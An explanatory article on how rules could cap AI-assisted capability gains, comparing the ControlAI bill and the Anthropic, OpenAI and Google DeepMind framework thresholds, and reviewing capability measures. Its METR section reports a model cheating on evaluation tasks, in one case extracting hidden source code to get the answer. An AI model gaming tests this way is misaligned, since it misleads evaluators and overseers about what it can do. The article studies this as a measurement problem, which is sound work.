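# Thresholds on the size of capability gains attributable to AI research assistance

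## What a threshold on AI-assisted capability gains is

A threshold on AI-assisted capability gains is a rule that lets a company use AI systems to help build its next AI model, as long as that help does not produce too large a jump in what the new model can do. If the jump exceeds the threshold, the company faces some consequence, such as a duty to report or an order to stop. To apply the rule, somebody has to show that the jump was large and that the AI help caused it, even though the company was probably adding computing power, staff and data in the same months.

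The worry behind such rules dates back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* traces today's talk of "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems, in a loop) to ideas like his. Leading AI companies now discuss it as a practical matter. Anthropic published a long piece on it in June 2026, and OpenAI had described it in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

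### How developers build a model, and where AI helps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To build one, a developer gathers a large body of text and other data, writes software that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and starts a training run, in which the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Many small experiments come before the big run, because nobody knows in advance which training recipe will work best. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide this work into engineering (writing the code, building the infrastructure, supervising the run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next).

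Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds (a little under four months). Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer training method needs to reach the same performance. If an old method took 100 units of compute to reach a given test score and a new one takes 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the developer can either train an equally good model with half the compute or use the same compute to train a stronger one.

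AI research assistance is work by AI systems that helps develop other AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing methods. The successor model is the later model whose capability gain is being explained. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts lines that went into production and excludes scripts and experimental code. Line counts are a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found "some marketing" in the company's account, along with a lot of sincere belief.

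Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people are still better at choosing which problem to work on. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. It measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This matters for any rule about capability gains because AI can do a great deal of impressive work on a project without improving the next model.

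### Ban, permit, or draw a line

A rule-maker worried about this can forbid AI systems from improving AI systems, allow it freely, or allow it up to some limit.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposed the ban in *A Narrow Path* (2024) as a safety condition called "No AIs improving AIs". The condition is meant to keep the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop a determined actor from using AI to get past other limits. It forbids AIs from playing a major role in research that improves AIs, so an assistant that corrects typos or writes trivial functions is acceptable. It applies only to "found systems", which developers find by mathematical optimisation, and not to programs that people write by hand.

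The main objection to the ban is the amount of work it could stop. Limiting it to found systems spares a lot of ordinary software, but not the tools that AI engineers most want to use, because training is an optimisation and so every large language model is a found system. For those tools, the ban's reach depends on the word "major". Suppose an engineer lets an assistant write a routine that searches for good training settings, and then edits it. She could have written it herself in an afternoon. Two honest inspectors could easily disagree about whether the routine is trivial and how much editing makes it her own work, and a company with money at stake will contest every such judgement. Depending on how strict the inspectors are, the ban could stop most of the day's work or very little of it. The objection has grown stronger since 2024. Anthropic's figures suggest that a strict reading would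 have affected a few per cent of its code then and would affect most of it now.

Drafters could soften a ban by exempting small gains. ControlAI's latest text, a draft law, has no such exemption where one would expect it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the UK Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is looking at narrower measures.

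Section 14 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it an offence to engage intentionally in "automated AI research and development", with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for an individual. Section 6 defines this activity by its objective, which is to enable AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. "To a substantial extent" refers to how much of the research the AI does, and the offence does not depend on how much better the resulting model is.

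Agents designed the experiments in Anthropic's April project, so it would probably count as an offence unless a researcher signed off on each stage in advance, even though its result did not carry over cleanly to large models. A company whose staff approve every AI-written plan beforehand could double its rate of progress and commit no offence under section 14. This is coherent, since ControlAI is regulating who decides, but someone concerned with the speed of progress would want the rule to apply to the second company rather than the first.

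Section 13 of the bill contains something like a test of size. It covers "material" improvements in certain dangerous skills, including cyberattack and the manipulation of people. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. The definition includes no number and applies regardless of what caused the improvement.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* comes close to the other extreme, permission. AI research assistance stays lawful, and the government focuses on monitoring it and being able to respond. The recommendations have to be worth adopting even if automated AI research never amounts to much. They also must not disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The list suits people who doubt that the loop of AI improving AI will ever close. It offers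 less to those who expect the loop to close quickly, because a government that can see a problem still needs an agreed point at which to act. Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

A threshold supplies the trigger and answers the cost objection fairly directly, because inspectors no longer need to sort functions into trivial and major ones. Engineers can use whatever tools they like, and the rule applies only when the resulting gains exceed the threshold. But the rule-maker has to make a harder measurement, and may not have the result until the successor model exists.

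A threshold on the size of a single gain can also miss large cumulative progress, because most progress in AI comes from many small improvements that compound. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, set an AI agent to experiment on training code, and it found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes gave an 11% speedup on a larger (still fairly small) model. No sensible threshold would forbid an 11% speedup, but ten such rounds in a row would make training 1.11¹⁰, or about 2.8, times as fast, and a limit on each step would allow all of them. A drafter may therefore prefer to limit the rate of gain over a period instead of the size of one jump.

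### The two tests

The rule's size test determines whether the gain, or the rate of gain, is large enough to count, and its attribution test determines whether AI research assistance caused it. A gain can pass either test without passing the other. A developer that only buys ten times as many chips may make a very large gain that owes little to AI assistance. If a developer replaces half its engineers with AI agents, most of its progress may come from AI even though it still advances at the usual pace.

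A rule that tested only the size of a capability gain would be far easier to apply than one that also tested its cause, and a model that can help somebody build a weapon is dangerous whether chips or AI agents made it so. The usual argument for considering cause is that AI assistance can create a feedback loop. When it produces a gain, the successor model is a better assistant, so the next gain may come sooner and at little extra expense, whereas a developer that advanced by doubling its compute has to pay for another doubling. This argument is good but incomplete, because a successor that owes its gains entirely to compute is just as useful an assistant in the next round. An attribution test can establish that the loop is already contributing, and by how much. For a rule-maker who cares only about what a model can do, the test makes the rule harder to apply without any benefit.

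Attributing a gain to AI assistance requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the assistance, with everything else specified. Karpathy's case is easy because anybody can run the old code on the same machine and time it. Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026 shows why everything else must be specified. The company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its newest model, compared with what they would have produced with no AI models at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. The answer would presumably have been smaller if the comparison had been with the previous year's models. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a rule has no definite meaning unless it specifies one. The poll also measured only people's estimates of their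 own output, and a fourfold rise in output need not make the next model four times better by any measure. Anthropic has found, for example, that human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

Suppose a developer's model scores 100 on a capability index, a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks, and its successor scores 120 a year later. The developer used to gain about 10 points a year. The rule sets the threshold at 15 points, and the total gain is clearly larger. But during that year the developer also doubled its training compute, hired a third more researchers, bought a large new body of data and used AI systems in nearly all of the work.

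Suppose a model scores 100 and its successor, a year later, scores 120. If the successor would have scored 110 without AI assistance but with the same chips, staff and data, AI would seem to account for 10 of the 20 points. If it would have scored 107 with AI assistance but without the extra compute, compute would seem to account for 13. Those add up to 23 points, more than the entire gain, even before counting the new staff and data. This happens because AI and compute are what economists call complementary inputs. AI agents that propose experiments are more useful when there are chips to run them on, and chips are more useful when there are good experiments to run, so removing either one also removes part of the other's value.

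The developer's lawyer can truthfully say that without the extra compute the gain would have been 7 points, below the threshold. The regulator's lawyer can truthfully say that without AI it would have been 10, also below the threshold. Both claims would hold even with perfect information, and in reality nobody can run the year again. The categories also overlap. AI agents may have written the software that kept the additional chips busy and sorted the purchased data, in which case some of the gain credited to compute or data is really due to AI assistance. It is also unclear what to assume about the year without AI. A company without AI tools might have hired even more engineers, and including them in the counterfactual reduces the share of the gain attributed to AI.

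Somebody who wants a threshold anyway has a series of decisions to make, and the early ones constrain the later ones:

1. What wording to use, and what happens when a developer crosses the line. Some AI companies have already written versions into their own safety policies.
2. Which measure of capability to trust.
3. Whether to convert gains into effective compute, a unit that counts better methods as if they were more chips.
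4. Which rate of progress to treat as normal.
5. Whether to test before training, on a forecast, or afterwards, on the finished model.
6. What evidence to demand about the counterfactual, and whether to require randomized trials.
7. How to divide a gain among AI, people and compute when the shares overlap, as they do above.
8. Whether to give up on measuring the capability gain and cap the speedup of research instead.
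9. Which legal standard of causation to adopt.
10. Whether to count AI contributions that come from outside the developer, such as a method that another company's AI found and published.
11. How to catch a developer that credits its staff or its chips with work that AI did.

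## Writing the threshold: the versions already in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on the severe risks their models could pose, and each policy contains a clause about AI speeding up AI development. These clauses set the point at which the companies tighten their own safeguards, and none forbids AI research assistance as such, but they are the closest thing to working wording for anyone drafting a threshold. Anthropic has also rewritten its clause often enough that drafters can see from the successive versions where a first draft goes wrong.

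### Anthropic: from effective compute to aggregate capability

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the lower level if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reaches the higher level if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic considers this level reached if it observes or projects that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it grew in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

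Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold in an average year of that period. It multiplied 4.2 for training compute by 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and by 3 for post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after the main training run. Two such years compound to 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. Anthropic describes the factor of 3 as an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. The threshold would be about 550 with a factor of 2 and about 2,200 with a factor of 4.

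This definition requires an increase of a certain size but doesn't require that AI research assistance caused it. The headline includes the word "cause", but a thousandfold increase from any source would satisfy the detailed wording, so a developer could meet the threshold by buying an extraordinary number of chips. Because the definition refers to the most capable model in the world, Anthropic could also meet it without doing anything, if a competitor's model achieved the increase.

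Version 2.2, however, required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, that of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked (Anthropic, 2026).

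Two weeks later Anthropic introduced version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It described the acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which aggregate capabilities improve or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

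The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose that AI assistants let every researcher design twice as many experiments while the number of chips stays the same. The researchers would report that their productivity had doubled, but the experiments would have to wait for chips, and the models would improve perhaps a quarter faster. The median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026 reported a fourfold rise in output, which would have put the company over the threshold on the productivity reading. Anthropic presented the change as a minor clarification, but later acknowledged in its changelog that it involved some changes of substance. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, in April and May, dealt mainly with other subjects.

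### Version 3.4, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. A developer can cross its threshold for automated R&D by having models that could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which must meet both a size test and an attribution test.

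The size test is a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because growth compounds. The ninefold figure is only an example, and Anthropic does not commit to any figure for the baseline.

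Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, so a forecast is enough. The doubling also has to hold against two baselines at once: the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, and the fastest rate of extended progress that it has observed without them. If E is the expected rate and F the fastest past rate, the observed rate has to reach twice whichever is larger:

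observed rate ≥ 2 × max(E, F)

Suppose a developer's fastest past rate is 10 points a year on a capability index. In a year when chips are suddenly plentiful, it might expect to gain 18 points without AI assistance and actually gain 24. That is 2.4 times the fastest past rate but only 1.3 times the expected rate, so the developer has not crossed the threshold. In a year when chips are scarce, it might expect to gain only 5 points without AI assistance and actually gain 10. AI has doubled progress, but the total only matches the fastest past rate, so the developer has not crossed the threshold in this case either.

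Anthropic rewrote the clause in July to address whether a developer crosses the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, but is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. It decided that the developer does not, because the trend may continue if the slowdown in everything else keeps cancelling out the speedup from AI. The company wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to turn into a test.

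The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the decline in non-AI progress cannot keep offsetting AI's contribution if that contribution keeps growing. In the lean year, the progress that does not depend on AI has only 5 points left to lose, while AI's contribution has no such limit. If the non-AI part falls by a point a year while AI's part doubles, the total goes from 10 to 14 to 23, and the developer crosses the line two years after AI was already responsible for half its progress. AI's part may stop growing, in which case nothing has gone wrong. A drafter who wants to stop an explosion can accept Anthropic's choice, but one who wants early warning should also track the gap between the observed and expected rates. Anthropic allows that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

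A footnote defines "extended" progress as progress over at least three model generations, which stops one lucky release from setting the baseline. If a single model once improved at a rate of 20 points a year, but the best run of three generations averaged 10, the baseline is 10 and the developer needs 20 points a year to cross the threshold, not 40. The footnote doesn't define "generation", and three generations could take nine months or three years depending on how a company numbers its releases. It also applies only to the baseline, and Anthropic sets no minimum period for the doubling itself.

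The attribution test is loose. It has to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to other factors such as more staff, more compute or general productivity. "Plausible" is a low bar, since in a company where AI writes most of the code it would be hard to call such an attribution implausible. Anthropic's one-line summary of the test uses "likely", which is a higher bar, and the policy does not specify which word governs. It also gives no number for "substantially". The phrase "as opposed to" suggests that a doubling is due either to AI or to something else, but AI and compute are complementary inputs and a doubling may depend on both. It is also debatable whether a coding assistant that everybody in the company uses counts as automation or as "general productivity".

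How much this clause matters depends on how the company calculates the expected rate. If the company estimates the rate it would have reached with the same chips and staff but no AI assistance, the gap between the observed and expected rates is already AI's contribution, apart from luck and error, so the size test covers most of the attribution. If it extends an old trend line instead, a surge in chips will look like acceleration, and only the word "plausible" would prevent the company from attributing that acceleration to AI.

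The sentence ends with one more condition. The doubling must be attributable to automation "such that" a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. If this is a separate requirement, AI assistance that doubled progress once and then levelled off would not meet the threshold. The July changelog supports that reading.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, approve the company's periodic Risk Reports, which include its view on whether it has crossed a threshold. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy, must also approve a report that leans heavily on comparisons with competitors. Under version 2.2 Anthropic treated a failure to rule a threshold out as a crossing. Under 3.4 the threshold is met if the company determines that it is. (Whether its progress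 in 2026 met the test is a question that both Anthropic and an outside evaluator took up.)

The consequences have also softened. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the higher level needed, at a minimum, security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing it. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, more testing of its models and safeguards, and Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews. It now recommends security against the strongest attackers for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. It does commit to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

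### OpenAI: one fifth of the time

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Version 2 (OpenAI, 2025) made AI self-improvement a separate category, which had previously been part of a broader category called "Model Autonomy". OpenAI said it made the change because of the risk of a rapid acceleration in capabilities that is hard to track.

The category has two levels. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This tests uplift, or how much better people work with AI than without it. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI recognises this by either of two signs. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a model causing a generational improvement, such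 as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI's example of the faster pace is one generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A developer would go from between two and three generations a year to thirteen. Anthropic's illustrative baseline is a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. Five times that rate, sustained for a year, would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 at twice the rate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) singles out this Critical level as more quantitative than the mostly qualitative indicators around it.

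The fraction is the only precise part. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the indicator fires too late, and that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, give a way to compare one release with another, or specify "several months". The missing definition seems the most serious of these omissions, because OpenAI chooses what to call its models. A company that released many small upgrades might never show a generational improvement, however fast the upgrades added up.

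The lagging indicator measures the speedup against a fixed baseline, the year 2024, and not against what would have happened without the model. The model has to be "causing" the improvement, but OpenAI does not specify how much of the speedup must come from the model. Suppose that extra chips alone would have cut a generation from 20 weeks to 10, and AI assistance then cut it from 10 to 4. The whole speedup is fivefold, and AI's part is 2.5-fold. On a loose reading, OpenAI has crossed the threshold, because the model helped to cause an improvement that took one fifth of the time. On a strict reading it has not, because the model must account for the full factor of five.

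An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the published safety report on GPT-5.5.

OpenAI sets the most severe consequence of the three companies. At the Critical level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that version 2 leaves those safeguards unspecified. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by specifying them itself, although a separate clause requires them to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. It may also adjust the safeguards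 if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer.

OpenAI has since had to apply a Critical level, though for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named as Astra. It did not wait for proof that Astra had reached the level. A drafter could also make failure to rule out the level the standard in the self-improvement clause, where it would matter more, because waiting for proof there would mean waiting through several months of fivefold progress.

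### Google DeepMind: faster than historical rates

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included capability levels for machine learning research since its first version in May 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither "Machine Learning R&D Uplift Level 1" nor "Autonomy Level 1", as the levels were then called.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an acceleration level and an automation level. A model reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially", define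 the period for "historical rates" or set a minimum duration. A forecast cannot trigger the acceleration level because the acceleration must already have happened, but the company sets earlier alert thresholds to warn it that a level may be close.

Google DeepMind makes a sensible point about evidence that the other two companies could adopt. When a company tests whether its model could help a terrorist, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from the model. For machine learning research, Google DeepMind expects nobody to try significantly harder than it does itself, so it may use its own record of accelerating research as evidence, in addition to formal tests. This evidence is more direct than any benchmark, but it means the company both supplies the main evidence and judges it.

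A model at the acceleration level should have Security Level 3, on a scale aligned with one that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Google DeepMind can accept less if it matches the security that others apply to similar models. It must also write a safety case, an argument that outsiders could assess, showing how it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company's "appropriate governance function" must accept that case before any external release or high-risk internal use. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments because they can also pose risk.

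The framework's glossary gives automating machine learning research as an example of high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind is therefore the only one of the three companies whose threshold puts a direct condition on AI research assistance. Its staff would need approval to let a model above the threshold automate their research, but they could keep developing its successor by other means.

### The three texts side by side

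| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, observed or expected | Time needed for a generational model improvement | Rate of AI progress, already observed |
| Baseline | Twice both the expected rate and the fastest extended past rate, each without significant AI contributions | One fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | "Historical rates", with no period given |
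| Attribution wording | "Plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation | The model is "causing" the improvement | People have used the model to accelerate development, "resulting in" faster progress |
| Duration | None for the doubling; the past rate must span at least three model generations | "Several months" | None |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with board oversight | "The appropriate governance function" |
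| What follows | Security projects, logging, outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Security Level 3; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

The developer whose model went from 100 to 120 points in a year used to gain 10 a year and would have gained 10 again without AI assistance. Under Anthropic's wording, the developer has crossed the threshold unless the "greater acceleration" condition excludes it, because the observed rate is exactly twice both baselines and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. Under OpenAI's lagging indicator, it is far from the threshold, which requires progress to speed up by a factor of five. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it has probably crossed if a doubling counts as substantial. More careful measurement would not reconcile these three results.

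### If a law borrowed the wording

Vague wording in a company policy mainly hurts readers, who cannot tell what the company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would still score only 54%, three times the current median. Legislation has nonetheless begun to rely on such frameworks. A law that copied a threshold and attached a penalty would expose the gaps in its wording, because a developer facing a halt would contest language that nobody previously had reason to contest.

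The simplest change in a statute would be to the word "we". Anthropic's threshold depends on what "we observe", "we'd expect" and "we determine", so a statute would have to name someone else to make those judgments or give the developer's own finding legal effect. It would also have to specify whose progress counts, because "AI progress" in the texts of Anthropic and Google DeepMind could mean the company's or the whole industry's. It would be odd to stop one laboratory because another had automated its research.

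"Plausible" would probably not carry over from company policy into law. It suits a company that wants to take precautions early and loses little from a false alarm. If the consequence were an order to stop training, almost any year of fast progress at a developer that relies on AI for its coding would be enough to trigger it. A legislature would want a stronger word for such an order, but could reasonably keep "plausible" for a duty to report.

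Anthropic reworded its threshold twice in the five months after February 2026, and both changes removed ambiguities. Parliaments do not work that quickly, so a law would do better to state the aim and let a regulator define the measure and the baseline in rules it can amend. A company that can revise its own threshold can also move it as it gets close, a problem that need not arise when a regulator makes the revisions.

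## Choosing the measure of capability

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, so applying it requires a way to measure those capabilities. No existing measure meets all four of the following requirements. The measure must give a much better model a visibly higher score, and its scale must give "twice as fast" a definite meaning. It must also cover the abilities that concern whoever set the threshold, and two people who choose the tests separately and in good faith should get roughly the same result.

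### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of problems a model solves. Such scores are easy to understand, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then solve nearly every problem, so their scores no longer show which is better.

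Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports results on 35 of them. The model solved each one on all ten attempts. If a rule had measured gains on Cybench, no successor to that model could have shown any gain.

A benchmark can hide a gain well before scores reach 100%. In early comparisons, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the benchmarks were close to saturation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.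 A regulator who relied on the older tests could easily have missed the difference.

Making the questions harder only shifts the range of capability that a benchmark can measure. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level. Spreading out the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves few questions at each level, so the result is noisy.

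Percentage scores also make a poor scale for a rule about rates of improvement. A score that rises from 40% to 80% has doubled and cannot double again. A rise from 98% to 99% looks trivial but halves the number of failures.

### Capability indexes

Examiners have long had to compare people who took different tests. Item response theory is a family of statistical models for doing this. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as linking a trait that can't be observed directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. A pupil who gets hard questions right is probably able, and a question that able pupils get wrong is probably hard, so the statistician estimates ability and difficulty together and puts pupils and questions on one scale.

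Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions, and Epoch uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For the developer whose model scored 100 and whose next model scored 120, suppose α is 0.1 on three benchmarks.

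| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 100 | Successor at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95% | 99% |
| 110 | 27% | 73% |
| 160 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The same 20-point gain adds 46 percentage points on the middle benchmark and very little on the other two. To build an index, the statistician works backwards from the recorded scores, using a computer to adjust every C, D and α until the formula reproduces those scores as closely as possible.

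Models can be compared without each taking every test, because some tests are shared between them. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of a mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. The two models can be compared through the mock competition, though they have no other useful test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks.

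The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen any other pair of numbers, so a model at 120 is not 20% better than one at 100. Ratios between yearly gains don't depend on this choice, because replacing every score C with kC + s, where k > 0, multiplies every gain by k. A year that gains 20 points on the current scale is twice as fast as one that gains 10, and remains so under any such rescaling. A rule about doubling the rate of progress needs this property, which percentage differences between scores lack.

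The index is least reliable for the newest model. Anthropic keeps its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which left a wide margin of error around its score. Anthropic's greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

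The weighting has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues use a benchmark's average score instead of the result on each question, so splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight in the index, though the questions and answers are the same. A rule would have to fix the benchmarks and their grouping before anyone trains the successor. That would also limit a developer's ability to deliberately pick favourable ones.

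A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A developer that shifts its effort from images to code may change its models' index scores without making them better or worse overall. Even so, the index accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with 62% for the median benchmark they could test.

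### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete, timed by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks of two hours, the horizon is two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

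*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Hours are easier for legislators to interpret than index points. A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but the model with the four-hour horizon cannot necessarily do twice as much of a job. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors points out that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix.

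The supply of long tasks limits how high the measure can reliably go. In May 2026 METR warned that its results were unreliable above 16 hours. A month later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was wide because little data remained for the long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

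The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of how to treat cheating changes the estimate by about 18 months of progress. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may or may not have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability and counting it as a success can overstate it. METR's normal practice would also be awkward to use with a threshold, because more cheating would lower a model's score and keep its developer further from the threshold.

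The margins of error are wide even without cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) also estimated in March that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

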